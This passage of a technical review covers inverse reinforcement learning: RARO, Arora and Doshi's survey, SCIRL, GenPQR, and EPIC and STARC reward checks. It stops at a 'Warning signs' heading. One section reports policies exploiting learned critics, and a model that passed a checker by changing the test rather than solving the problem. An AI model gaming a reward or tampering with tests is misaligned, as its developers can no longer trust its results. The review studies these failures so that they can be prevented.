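Once the policy writes like the demonstrator, a critic that judges one answer at a time can only guess, which makes the reward noisy. Letting the critic declare a tie avoids this. If a tie is worth 0.55, the critic should pick an answer only when the pick has more than a 55% chance of being correct.

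The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of varied math problems. For poetry, GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each of about 40,000 published poems and later compared the model's poems with the originals. The "best alternative" in the table is the strongest of three other methods that don't use a checker, including DPO.

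| Task | Model size | Fine-tuning | Best alternative | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, % correct | 1.5B | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, % correct | 1.5B | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| | 3B | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| | 7B | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, % of wins | 7B | 5.9 | 5.1 | 25.0 | none available |

With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, RARO nearly matched training with a checker on Countdown but scored 7 to 10 points lower on DeepMath. With only 256 tokens, RARO solved 33.1% of Countdown problems, fewer than fine-tuning did. Each training step took 15 to 32% longer than with a checker, and RARO also needed more steps.

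DeepMath resembles a task with a checker, because the critic sees the reference answer and a correct answer will usually match it. Countdown is a better test because different expressions can make 24. The method is meant for tasks like poetry, where the 7B model won four times as often with it as after fine-tuning. Poetry scores rose overall during training but fluctuated more than scores on the other tasks.

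### Two successors from 2026

In July 2026, Damani, Puri and colleagues combined a critic with a checker in *Right in the Right Way*. Their method, VARL, gives an answer no reward if it fails the check. If it passes, the reward is the critic's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it. They tested it on fixing bugs in Python programs. A model trained with only the checker produced correct programs but often rewrote them from scratch, despite instructions not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits small, like those of human programmers. With the critic alone, the edits were small but accuracy did not improve. A critic can learn the size of a typical edit from examples much more easily than it can learn to tell whether a program works.

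Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) got a better result without a checker in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. Their critic, which they call a judge, is a separate model that can be larger than the policy. It receives the question and one answer but not the reasoning, and the reward is its estimated probability that the answer is a reference answer. If the judge becomes too accurate, the method skips some of the judge's updates so that the policy can catch up.

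Bou and colleagues' method matched reinforcement learning with a checker on multiplying four-digit numbers when the judge had 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. On a version of Countdown in which the model edits a small program, a 32-billion-parameter judge led to better results than the checker after 4,000 steps. They trained their method for longer than the comparison runs, so the result shows what a judge can achieve with enough training but doesn't show that it is as efficient as a checker.

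Their success is consistent with Damani and colleagues' failure with a critic alone. A product or an arithmetic expression leaves little room for differences in style, so a judge has to rely on correctness, whereas a bug fix contains many other clues. Bou and colleagues also found that larger judges and longer training helped.

They then trained a model to write abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant applications from the title alone. Scientists had more trouble telling its abstracts from real ones than they did with abstracts by leading language models. But the reward measures how much an abstract resembles a funded one, so a convincing abstract that describes a bad experiment can still score well.

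### Can the policy exploit the reward?

A policy trained on a learned reward may find answers that score well for the wrong reasons. Sun and van der Schaar describe this problem for reward models trained on human comparisons. If the reward model stays fixed, training against it for too long makes the answers worse. Rewards learned from demonstrations are also vulnerable. When Li and colleagues left out the baseline, their reward gave short answers higher scores, and models trained on it lost to the fine-tuned models in most comparisons.

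Training the critic alongside the policy should help, because a trick stops working once the critic learns to detect it. But the critic can also lose the ability to detect old tricks. When Cai and colleagues trained without the store of old answers, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected. After about 300 steps the critic's reward fluctuated wildly, and eventually the critic labelled almost every comparison a tie. Accuracy on DeepMath ended at 35.4%, about the same as after fine-tuning.

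R-AIRL also keeps a store of past solutions, but its reward sometimes rose without a lasting gain in accuracy. This happened more often when the critic scored many tokens. Using the critic to choose among 16 finished solutions is safer because the model has far fewer chances to exploit the critic's errors.

Damani and colleagues provide the best evidence that demonstrations can prevent exploitation. They used the programming version of Countdown, in which a model can pass the check by changing the test instead of solving the problem. A model trained by reinforcement learning with the checker alone learned to cheat this way. Adding the critic made cheating rare and raised the share of problems the model really solved from 20% to 60%. A critic can easily spot test tampering when no demonstration does it, but a wrong answer that looks like the demonstrator's work would be much harder to catch.

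A critic that keeps changing is also a poor record of what the demonstrator values. Cai and colleagues report that their critic's preferred answers could differ greatly between stages of training, and that they could not extract a stable set of criteria from its written explanations. A critic that does no better than chance doesn't prove that the policy has become good either, since the critic may have failed to learn. Fanconi and colleagues therefore treat chance-level performance as a good sign only if accuracy on held-out questions also rises. Poems and grant abstracts have no such accuracy to measure, so developers need judgements from readers who had no part in the training.

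## Choosing a method: Arora and Doshi's survey and how it has held up

Researchers have recently applied IRL to language models, but most of the methods a newcomer has to choose among are older. Arora and Doshi wrote their survey to help with that choice. They released it as a preprint in 2018 and published a revised version in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021.

The survey leaves out behavioural cloning and other imitation methods that don't infer a reward, so it can't help a reader decide whether to use IRL at all. Arora and Doshi use the car merging onto a freeway as a running example, including when they discuss blocked sensors and changes in driving style.

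They fit most methods into a five-step template:

1. Model the demonstrator's behaviour as the solution of an MDP with an unknown reward.
2. Initialise the reward, for instance by setting all feature weights to zero.
3. Solve the MDP for the current reward.
4. Update the reward to bring the resulting behaviour closer to the demonstrator's.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the two are close enough.

The methods differ mainly in how they measure closeness in step 4, and the survey sorts them into four families on that basis.

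| Family | What it optimises | Examples | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | The demonstrator's lead over other behaviour, or the match between feature totals | Ng and Russell's programs, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, maximum margin planning, MWAL | Near-optimal demonstrators, when the aim is to act well |
| Entropy | The entropy of behaviour that matches the demonstrator's feature totals | Maximum entropy IRL and its deep version | Demonstrators whose choices vary |
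| Bayesian | The probability of each reward given the data, or its peak | PolicyWalk, Gaussian processes, maximum likelihood | Short records and useful prior knowledge |
| Classification and regression | The accuracy of a prediction, usually of the demonstrator's next action | SCIRL, CSI, regression trees, T-REX, AIRL | Problems where repeated planning costs too much |

The survey's families of methods overlap. Maximum likelihood is in the Bayesian family, although it can give the same weights as maximum entropy. AIRL trains a classifier, but its reward comes from the maximum entropy model. Arora and Doshi also report Ho and Ermon's result that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and MWAL are both special cases of causal entropy IRL with a penalty on the reward. The two differ only in which weights they allow.

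### SCIRL: inferring a reward with a classifier

A classifier that predicts the demonstrator's next action usually scores each action and picks the one with the highest score. An action-value function also scores each action. Klein, Geist and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, used this similarity to infer a reward without repeatedly solving the MDP. Their method is called Structured Classification-based IRL (SCIRL).

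When the reward is a linear function of features with weights w, the value of taking action a in state s and then following the demonstrator's policy is w · μ(s, a), where μ(s, a) is the expected total of each feature from that point on. SCIRL estimates these totals once and uses them as inputs to an ordinary linear classifier. The classifier's learned weights are the reward weights.

For the steady driver, the totals are as follows.

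| Junction | Road | Time to G | Toll to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | to A (taken) | 3 | 1 |
| S | to B | 4 | 0 |
| A | to B (taken) | 2 | 1 |
| A | to G | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the classifier has to score the driver's road at least 1 higher than the alternative. Time and tolls lower a road's score, so the driver's margins are w₁ − w₂ at S and 2w₂ − w₁ at A, and both must be at least 1. The smallest weights that satisfy this are again (3, 2), which value ten minutes at $1.50.

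A classifier that looked only at each road's own time and toll would return the weights (0.5, 0.5), which make ten minutes worth $1. Those weights make SABG and SBG equally good, so a car that planned with them might take a route the driver never uses. The classifier would not account for the toll that the free road from S to B saves later in the trip.

Estimating the totals means evaluating one policy, which is much easier than finding the best policy for every candidate reward, but it requires knowing what happens after actions the demonstrator didn't take. If the observer has only the demonstrator's own trajectories, Klein and colleagues suggest assuming that any other action postpones the demonstrator's by one step, so its totals are γ times as large. This shortcut would fail in the road network. When γ is below 1, postponing a penalty makes it smaller, so the classifier could score the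 driver's roads above the alternatives only by assigning a positive reward to delays or tolls.

Klein and colleagues proved that the demonstrator is nearly optimal under SCIRL's reward if the classifier makes few errors and the estimated totals are accurate. If the totals are exact, the demonstrator falls short of the best policy by at most

C × 2γεR_max / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the classifier's error rate and R_max is the largest reward in size. C is at least 1, and it is large if other policies often reach states that the demonstrator rarely visits. With γ = 0.9, a 1% error rate and C = 1, the limit is 1.8R_max, compared with a largest possible total of 10R_max. A zero reward would make every demonstrator optimal, but it would also leave the classifier guessing at random, so training is very unlikely to return it. The theorem does not narrow the range of rewards that fit.

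They tested SCIRL, with the shortcut, on a simulated three-lane highway where the demonstrator liked speed and disliked collisions and leaving the road. The reward had 729 features, one for each combination of the car's position, its speed and the position of the nearest other car. With about 100 recorded steps, SCIRL's reward led to driving as good as that from Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, which had an exact model of the traffic. SCIRL also ran about 100 times faster than 70 rounds of projection. An ordinary classifier trained on 400 steps did worse than SCIRL with about ten.

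### CSI and a modern successor

*A Cascaded Supervised Learning Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Piot and colleagues, 2013) introduced CSI, which needs no feature totals. A classifier first learns a score for every action. CSI treats these scores as action values, so the reward for each recorded step is the action's score minus γ times the best score in the next state. Regression then extends these rewards to other states. Arora and Doshi mistakenly describe the regression as a way to estimate the dynamics.

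CSI's weakness is that arbitrary offsets in the classifier's scores determine which of the many equivalent rewards it returns. Adding the same number to the scores of both roads out of A doesn't change which road scores higher, but it changes the inferred reward by potential shaping.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes this choice explicit. Its method, GenPQR, also starts with a classifier, which estimates the demonstrator's action probabilities. The observer then sets the value of a weighted average of each state's rewards across actions, and regression finds the one reward function that matches both this value and the probabilities. Putting all the weight on one action gives the anchor actions that economists use.

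Suppose we know that, for the varying driver, the direct road from A to G has a reward of −9.89 and the road from B to G has a reward of −3.30. The driver goes from A to B three times as often as they take the direct road, so the total reward for going through B must be ln 3 higher than −9.89, which is −8.79. Subtracting the −3.30 for the road from B to G leaves −5.49 for the road from A to B, which matches the fitted weights.

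The average can also come from a second data set that records outcomes but not actions, such as patients' results under standard care. In a simulated test with 20 actions, GenPQR's squared error in the reward fell from 0.44 with an anchor action alone to 0.21 when 5,000 such records were added.

### The five challenges

Arora and Doshi group the difficulties of IRL under five headings. The first is accurate inference, which is hard because many rewards fit the same behaviour. They were too generous in calling the methods' collective progress on this problem a key milestone. The methods they credit mostly choose one reward by a rule or spread probability over several, and neither approach shows which rewards the data rule out. Most of the results that do, such as those of Cao, Kim, Skalse and their colleagues, came out in 2021 or later.

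Generalisation means getting the reward right in states the demonstrator never visited. It can conflict with accuracy, because people using a method that extrapolates well may be tempted to collect fewer demonstrations, which makes the inferred reward less certain.

IRL is also sensitive to prior knowledge of the features and the dynamics. If the varying driver always means to turn towards A but misses the turn one day in five, the trips by SBG are accidents. An observer who assumes every turn is deliberate would treat them as evidence that the driver sometimes prefers the free road.

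The computation IRL requires grows quickly with the size of the problem, and larger problems also need more demonstrations. One remedy in the survey is to split the task. Kolter and colleagues taught a four-legged robot to walk over rough ground from demonstrations at separate levels, so no one had to demonstrate the whole task in full detail.

The last challenge is choosing between fitting the reward directly and finding a reward whose policy matches the demonstrator's actions. Arora and Doshi expect a directly fitted reward to transfer better, though its policy may not reproduce the recorded trajectories. Matching the policy works well when the demonstrations cover every state, but it suffers more than direct fitting when they don't. Piot, Geist and Pietquin ask in *Learning from Demonstrations* whether a learner that only has to imitate should estimate a reward at all.

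### Hidden steps, several drivers and unknown dynamics

The basic problem assumes that the observer sees every step, that one reward explains all the steps, and that the dynamics are known. For each assumption, the survey describes methods that don't require it.

**Hidden steps.** A merging car may not see another car until a lorry moves out of the way. Bogert and colleagues extended maximum entropy IRL to data with hidden parts. Their method uses the current weights to estimate what the observer missed, refits the weights to the completed data, then repeats both steps.

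Suppose a camera at S records which road the varying driver takes, but no one sees what happens at A. Starting from zero weights, the method assumes that the driver splits evenly at A, so the completed log has 40% of trips by SAG, 40% by SABG and 20% by SBG. The weights that fit this log are (2 ln 2, ln 2), or $2 for ten minutes. Under those weights the driver would split evenly at A, so the method stops after one round. The true value is $1.50. Many pairs of weights explain the 80% of trips towards A equally well, and the starting point determined which pair the method found. Running such a method from several starting points is a useful way to see whether the answer changes.

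If the observations are noisy instead of missing, another method in the survey adds the probability of each observation as an extra feature. The weight on that feature reflects how much the observer can trust the sensor.

A log may reflect several rewards, because two people share a car or one person drives differently before and after a merge. Suppose a log contains equal numbers of trips by the hurried driver, who always takes SAG, and the patient one, who always takes SBG. For a single reward to make both routes better than SABG, w₁ would have to be more than 2w₂ and less than w₂. Both weights would then have to be negative, which would mean that the driver enjoys delays and tolls.

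Babes-Vroman and colleagues group the trajectories while fitting the rewards. Their method starts with a guess at each reward, computes the probability that each trajectory came from each reward, refits every reward with the trajectories weighted by those probabilities, and repeats. With two rewards, it can separate the trips by SAG, which imply at least $2 for ten minutes, from the trips by SBG, which imply at most $1. The analyst has to choose the number of rewards for this method, but a Bayesian method that Arora and Doshi also cover infers it from the data.

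**Unknown dynamics.** Bogert and Doshi studied a robot that watches other robots patrol a hallway and can see only part of their route. They break each movement into smaller events, such as the left and right wheels turning. If each wheel turns as intended 95% of the time, independently of the other, a patroller trying to drive straight ahead succeeds about 90% of the time. Other movements use the same wheels, so the observer can estimate the chance of success even for movements it has never seen, which it could not do by counting how often each movement succeeds. Arora and Doshi warn that dynamics estimated from a few demonstrations can lead to very inaccurate rewards.

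### Which judgements still hold

Arora and Doshi's harshest criticism was that existing methods did not scale reasonably beyond a few dozen states or ten actions, which confined IRL mainly to toy problems. This was too pessimistic even in 2021. They report elsewhere in the survey that maximum entropy IRL had handled thousands of states and actions using approximations. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, had presented a method for large continuous problems where even computing a full policy is impractical. It approximates the reward only near the demonstrated trajectories.

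The criticism is even less accurate now. Google Maps has 200 million states, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step. GenPQR's squared error stayed below 0.5 as the number of actions rose from 5 to 40 with the same amount of data. The error of DeepPQR, an earlier method, rose above 4 because it learns action values only from steps where the demonstrator takes the anchor action, and those steps became rare.

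Still, the largest applications depend on problems whose structure makes them easier to solve. On a road map, for example, each action leads to one known place and each junction has only a few exits. Arora and Doshi suggested trying search methods modelled on cuckoos, fireflies and swarms to speed up IRL, but the gains have come from neural networks, sampling and planning that takes less computation.

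Arora and Doshi's complaint that theory offered little guidance on how much data IRL needs was fair at the time. Among the older methods, only Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and MWAL had come with an analysis of their data needs, until one for Ng and Russell's method appeared shortly before the survey. In December 2023, *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* noted that theory was still lacking for some standard settings, including learning from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, and that researchers had not agreed on how to measure the distance between two sets of rewards.

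Much of this gap has since closed. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) presents CATY-IRL, an algorithm that tests whether a candidate reward is compatible with the demonstrations. The user sets the accuracy and the acceptable chance of failure in advance. CATY-IRL estimates how much reward the demonstrator gets under the candidate and how much the best policy would get, and accepts the candidate if the difference is below a threshold. For the steady driver, the weights (1.5, 1) give a difference of zero and (0.5, 1) give 0.5, so a threshold of 0.25 accepts the first pair and rejects the second.

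Results for soft-optimal demonstrators now include the 1/n rates from 2026 and error bounds for GenPQR. The GenPQR bound contains a factor of 1/√p, where p is a lower limit on the probability of any action. If p falls from 20% to 0.2%, the factor grows tenfold. The steady driver never takes some roads, so p is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

The survey's third complaint, that IRL had no standard set of test problems, largely still stands. Researchers often reuse simulated robots, Atari games and small grids, but each group picks its own tasks, demonstrators and scores. Even a common set of tasks would not settle which method is best, because the ranking depends on whether the score measures behaviour in the same environment, behaviour in a new one, or the accuracy of the inferred reward.

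Two details in the survey could mislead a practitioner. Arora and Doshi write that a team used IRL to learn a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features, but the team set the final weights by hand. They also write that a lower β means more randomness in Bayesian IRL, but their formula makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/β), so a lower β means less. For example, the varying driver's two options at A differ in value by ln 3, so the driver picks the better one 75% of the time with β = 1 and 90% of the time with β = 0.5. The text would be right if the formula multiplied by β, as their formula for maximum likelihood does, since β = 0.5 would then lower the probability to 63%. Anyone who takes a value of β from a paper should check whether the paper divides or multiplies by it.

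### From situation to method

Cloning is still the first method to try for predicting behaviour under familiar conditions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) adds evidence for this from models of 52 people's choices. Its new method, SC-AIRL, predicted held-out choices better than every other reward-learning or adversarial method tested, but worse than cloning.

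The next question for a reader who does need a reward is whether the dynamics will change. Rawat and Rust conclude that predicting behaviour under new dynamics still requires a model of them. Methods that learn directly from recorded transitions avoid building one, but they assume that people know the true probabilities of what happens next. A driver who wrongly believes that a road is usually jammed would therefore appear to dislike that road.

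| Situation | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics, a few good features, choices that vary | Maximum causal entropy IRL | Habits or missing features distort the weights |
| Near-optimal demonstrations on many maps, and only the routes matter | Maximum margin planning | The weights may not reflect preferences |
| Known signs of all features, and a demonstrator who may be poor | MWAL, or LPAL for large problems | A wrong sign leads to bad behaviour |
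| Few demonstrations, and a need to know how uncertain the reward is | ValueWalk for small problems, QVIRL for large ones | The prior decides whatever the data do not |
| Linear features, consistent choices, and planning that costs too much to repeat | SCIRL | Poor estimates for actions the demonstrator never took |
| A large log, no model of the dynamics, and one known reward or average in each state | GenPQR | A false anchor still fits the log |
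| A simulator, and a reward that has to work under new dynamics | AIRL with a state-only reward | The true reward may depend on actions |
| A simulator, and only the policy matters | GAIL | No usable reward at the end |
| Poor demonstrations that someone can rank | T-REX | The policy may exploit errors in the reward |
| Gaps in the record | Maximum entropy IRL with hidden data | The answer may depend on the starting point |
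| Several people or goals in one log | Clustering with one reward per group | The wrong number of groups |

More than one row may apply. If two people share a car and its log has gaps, it is safer to separate the drivers first, using only complete trips, because a method that fills the gaps with one set of weights would blend their preferences.

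## Checking a recovered reward before using it

A recovered reward can fit the demonstrations and still lead to bad behaviour when a planner uses it. How much checking it needs depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate note that a reward used only for imitation need not match what the demonstrator wants. Arora and Doshi conclude that no single measure gives a complete evaluation, so it makes sense to start with the easiest check and add harder ones if the purpose requires them.

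### Predicting held-out choices

The easiest check is to leave some trajectories out of the fitting and see how well the model predicts them. Arora and Doshi describe counting how many recorded actions the learned policy reproduces. This count is crude, because one wrong action at a crucial junction can ruin a trip. It also penalises a model for the driver's variability, since even the best guess about the varying driver is right only 80% of the time at S and 75% at A. The average log-probability of the held-out trips is a better score. For this driver, no model can beat −0.95 per trip in the long run, and one that gives each of the three routes equal probability scores −1.10.

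A poor score on held-out trips shows that the features or the model of the demonstrator are wrong. A good score is weak evidence for the recovered reward, because a behavioral clone can get the same score without having a reward function. For example, the log-policy reward only restates how often the driver takes each road, but it predicts ordinary trips exactly as well as the weights on time and tolls do. The check is more demanding if the held-out trips come from different conditions, such as days with a different toll.

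### The value gap

The value gap is how much true reward is lost by following the learned policy instead of the demonstrator's:

gap = V(π_E) − V(π̂), with both values computed under the true reward

If the steady driver values ten minutes at $1.50, a car that takes SBG costs this driver $6.00 a trip instead of $5.50, a gap of 50 cents. A car that always takes SABG for the varying driver does better than its demonstrator, so its gap is −20 cents. The gap weights each error by its cost, unlike a count of matching actions.

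Computing the gap requires the true reward, so researchers mostly use the gap in simulations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that if the demonstrator is soft-optimal and the dynamics and discount factor stay the same, every reward that fits gives the same difference in value between any two policies. Researchers can then estimate the gap without the true reward, even from the log-policy reward, though only in units of the noise. But the estimate can be wrong if the model of the demonstrator is wrong. For the driver who takes SAG out of habit, the fitted reward would give SAG a higher value than SABG, although SAG costs that driver 50 cents more.

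A gap of zero doesn't show that the reward is right. SABG is the best route whether the weights value ten minutes at $1.10 or at $1.90, so the steady driver's gap is zero under both. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three states, where the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

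The gap is therefore more informative when measured in the environment where the reward will be used. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this and reports the error in the original reward separately. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the return in the changed environment as a share of the best possible return, and compares it with the returns of a clone and a random policy. Without such baselines, it's hard to tell whether 80% of the best possible return is a good result.

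### Comparing the rewards themselves

Even when the true reward is available, subtracting the learned reward from it road by road can mislead. Two rewards can differ greatly on a road and still predict the same trips. For the varying driver, the fitted weights give the road from S to B a reward of −9.89, but a reward of ln 3 for the road from A to B and 0 for all others, including the road from S to B, predicts the same trips. Two rewards can also be close on every road and rank the routes in opposite orders. The weights (0.003, 0.002) and (−0.003, −0.002) do this, with rewards that differ by less than 0.02 on every road.

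Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes potential shaping and scale before comparing. It first replaces each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capitals S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random. If shaping has added γΦ(s′) to the reward, the first term in the brackets subtracts it again. The second term cancels −Φ(s) in the same way, and the last removes any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

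Gleave and colleagues proved that planning with the learned reward loses at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true rewards, and K is large if the coverage distribution neglects transitions that the optimal policies make. The bound applies to any dynamics, including untested ones, but it is loose. Even with K = 1 and rewards of roughly equal size, it guarantees nothing unless D is below 1/8.

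The EPIC distance also depends on the transitions used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues built a "mirage" reward that equals the true one except near a single state, where it is higher than at the goal. The distance between the two rewards was only 0.00005 on transitions from an expert, because the expert never went near that state, but 0.40 on transitions from a mixture of expert and random behaviour.

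A very broad sample causes a different problem because EPIC can then require reward values for impossible transitions, such as driving from G to A. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned rewards are inaccurate outside their training data, and proposes a distance called DARD that accounts for the dynamics.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticise EPIC's bound because it grows with the size of the rewards rather than with the difference between the best and worst policies. If most of the reward is shaping, its size can be huge although the choice of policy matters little. A small EPIC distance is then compatible with losing most of what a good policy could gain. Their own family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), works in three steps:

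1. Pick a reference policy, such as one that chooses evenly among the actions, and compute its state values V under the reward. Replace the reward for each action with its average reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, minus the value of the present one.
2. Divide all the results by their overall size, for instance the square root of the sum of their squares.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards.

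The table applies the first two steps to three rewards for the road network.

| Road | Fitted weights | Standardised | ln 3 for A to B only | Standardised | Weights (1, 1) | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | −3.30 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 | −1 | −0.32 |
| S to B | −9.89 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.32 | −3 | 0.32 |
| A to G | −9.89 | −0.63 | 0 | −0.63 | −4 | −0.63 |
| A to B | −5.49 | 0.63 | 1.10 | 0.63 | −2 | 0.63 |
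| B to G | −3.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The first two rewards become identical, so their distance is 0. The weights (1, 1) are 0.89 away from both, on a scale from 0 to 2.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance of zero means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also proved that in finite environments, the worst-case loss lies between two fixed multiples of the distance, when loss is measured as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, the correlation with actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.778 for EPIC, and 0.782 for DARD.

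A STARC distance holds for only one set of dynamics, so it has to be recomputed with the dynamics of any new environment. After the diversion that makes the road towards A end at B, the distance between the fitted weights and the reward function that rewards only the road from A to B rises from 0 to 1. Estimates of the distance can also be poor when the states are continuous. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards whose true distance is 0, though the estimates still ranked the alternatives correctly.

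The scale of a reward matters for forecasting, but neither EPIC nor STARC checks it. After the same diversion, the log-policy reward has a STARC distance of 0 from the fitted weights, yet forecasts made with it badly underestimate how often the driver would choose the better road.

A simpler measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, compares how two rewards rank whole trajectories. It is 1 if the rankings agree and −1 if they are reversed. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses it because training policies in its environments would require too many resources. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports values of 0.60 to 0.72 for its method on three simulated robots, but only for trajectories that came up during training. Comparing trajectories with different starting points can also mislead, because shaping changes their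 total rewards by different amounts. When Gleave and colleagues correlated total rewards in such a task, they got a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards.

All these measures need the true reward or a trusted substitute. Without either, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards produced by different methods or data sets, since a reward that several methods agree on is more likely to be right. This agreement is weak evidence if all the methods make the same mistake about the demonstrator.

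### Training a new policy on the reward

Retraining can test a learned reward even when the true reward is unknown. The tester freezes the learned reward, trains a new policy on it from scratch, and has someone judge whether the policy behaves acceptably. This test is especially important for adversarial methods such as AIRL, because the policy trained alongside the reward may do well even if the reward can't train a new one.

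Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze where a point has to go around a wall to reach a goal. The table gives the average true return, where values closer to zero are better, and the EPIC distance for the mixture of expert and random behaviour.

| Reward | EPIC distance | Policy trained alongside | New policy | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | | −5.2 | −6.6 |
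| Learned from reward labels | 0.03 | | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.06 | | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.40 | | −30.4 | −29.1 |

AIRL's own policies performed about as well as one trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on AIRL's rewards failed in the same maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable only for the transitions AIRL's policy made, and an untrained policy makes different ones.

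Fu and colleagues had reported that a policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward consistently reached the goal in this task after the wall moved. *f-IRL* (2020) could not match their published AIRL results on the ant with two disabled legs. A transfer result from one implementation may therefore not hold in another.

The problem also occurs outside mazes. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) gave a standard adversarial method 100 expert trajectories for each of several simulated robots. When they retrained on the final rewards in the original environments, the ant's return was negative, and the other robots stopped improving well short of the expert. Older methods plan from scratch for every candidate reward, so retraining is part of the fitting, but adversarial methods skip this safeguard to save time.

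It helped a great deal to keep trajectories from all earlier policies, average several discriminators, and occasionally restart the policy from scratch. Sapora and colleagues then searched for a shaping term that made the reward easier to learn from. With these changes and the shaping term, new policies did better than clones when 5% of actions were random and when the robots' limbs had different lengths.

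Training a better policy during reward learning can produce a worse reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from comparisons between trajectories of a simulated running robot. When they trained the original policy more between rounds of comparisons, it ran better, but new policies trained on the finished reward did worse. They think this is probably because the comparisons came to include mostly good running, so the reward gave little guidance to a policy that couldn't yet run well. In a small grid world, nearly half the new policies trained on a single reward network did much worse than the original policy. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

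A method can also produce a poor policy but a useful reward. In *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), a study of Arctic shipping routes, a relative of AIRL called PEMIRL produced a policy that reached its goal only 4.2% of the time, yet its reward could train a working policy. A policy trained on GAIL's frozen discriminator reached 62% of held-out goals, although in theory that discriminator becomes useless as a reward. Maximum causal entropy IRL generated the most realistic complete routes, while those from AIRL and PEMIRL were 12 to 14 times too long. Because a reward can work well for training a policy and poorly for generating routes, it has to be tested on the task it will be used for.

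A good reward can also produce a poor policy in retraining if the learning algorithm is at fault. In a simulation, training on the true reward with the same algorithm and budget shows what the algorithm can achieve. The length of training matters too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies on corrected rewards in three tasks and got near-optimal results, but in a blood-glucose task the policy deteriorated when training ran much longer. The paper recommends retraining for the same number of steps as in reward learning. This is sensible, but a reward that works only for a fixed amount of training has a flaw that a better optimiser may expose.

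A recovered reward that passes a check in the original environment can still fail in a changed one. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward network that closely matched the true reward on its training data. In a modified grid world, an agent following the same network's rewards would have gone to an object that destroys the goal, earning a true return of zero.

### Raising a toll

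For a small problem, checking a recovered reward in a changed environment takes only arithmetic. The weights (1, 1) and (0.6, 0.4) both make the steady driver's route optimal on the original roads. Suppose the toll from A to B rises from $1 to $1.60.

| Route | Time | Toll | Cost with (1, 1) | Cost with (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | 2 | 3 | 5.0 | 2.40 |
| SABG | 3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 2.44 |
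| SBG | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.40 |

The first pair switches to SBG. The second pair also gives up SABG, but only just, and is indifferent between SAG and SBG.

The margins show in advance how easily each plan would change. Dividing them by the toll weight converts them to dollars. With (1, 1), the margin at S is zero, so any rise in the toll changes the plan. With (0.6, 0.4), both margins are 50 cents, and each shrinks by the amount the toll rises, so the plan stays the same for an increase of up to 50 cents, but not for one of 60.

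Another check is to test the whole range of rewards that fit. At the new toll, SABG is not the best route for any value of ten minutes. Drivers who value ten minutes at less than $1.50 should take SBG, and those who value them at more should take SAG. If the model is right, we can therefore predict that the steady driver will change route, but we can't tell from the log which route they will choose.

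SABG is still the safest single route under Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case rule, even though it isn't the best route for any reward in the range. Its loss is at most 60 cents a trip.

To narrow the range, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects the next demonstrations in an environment chosen because behaviour there depends on combinations of weights that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

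### Warning signs

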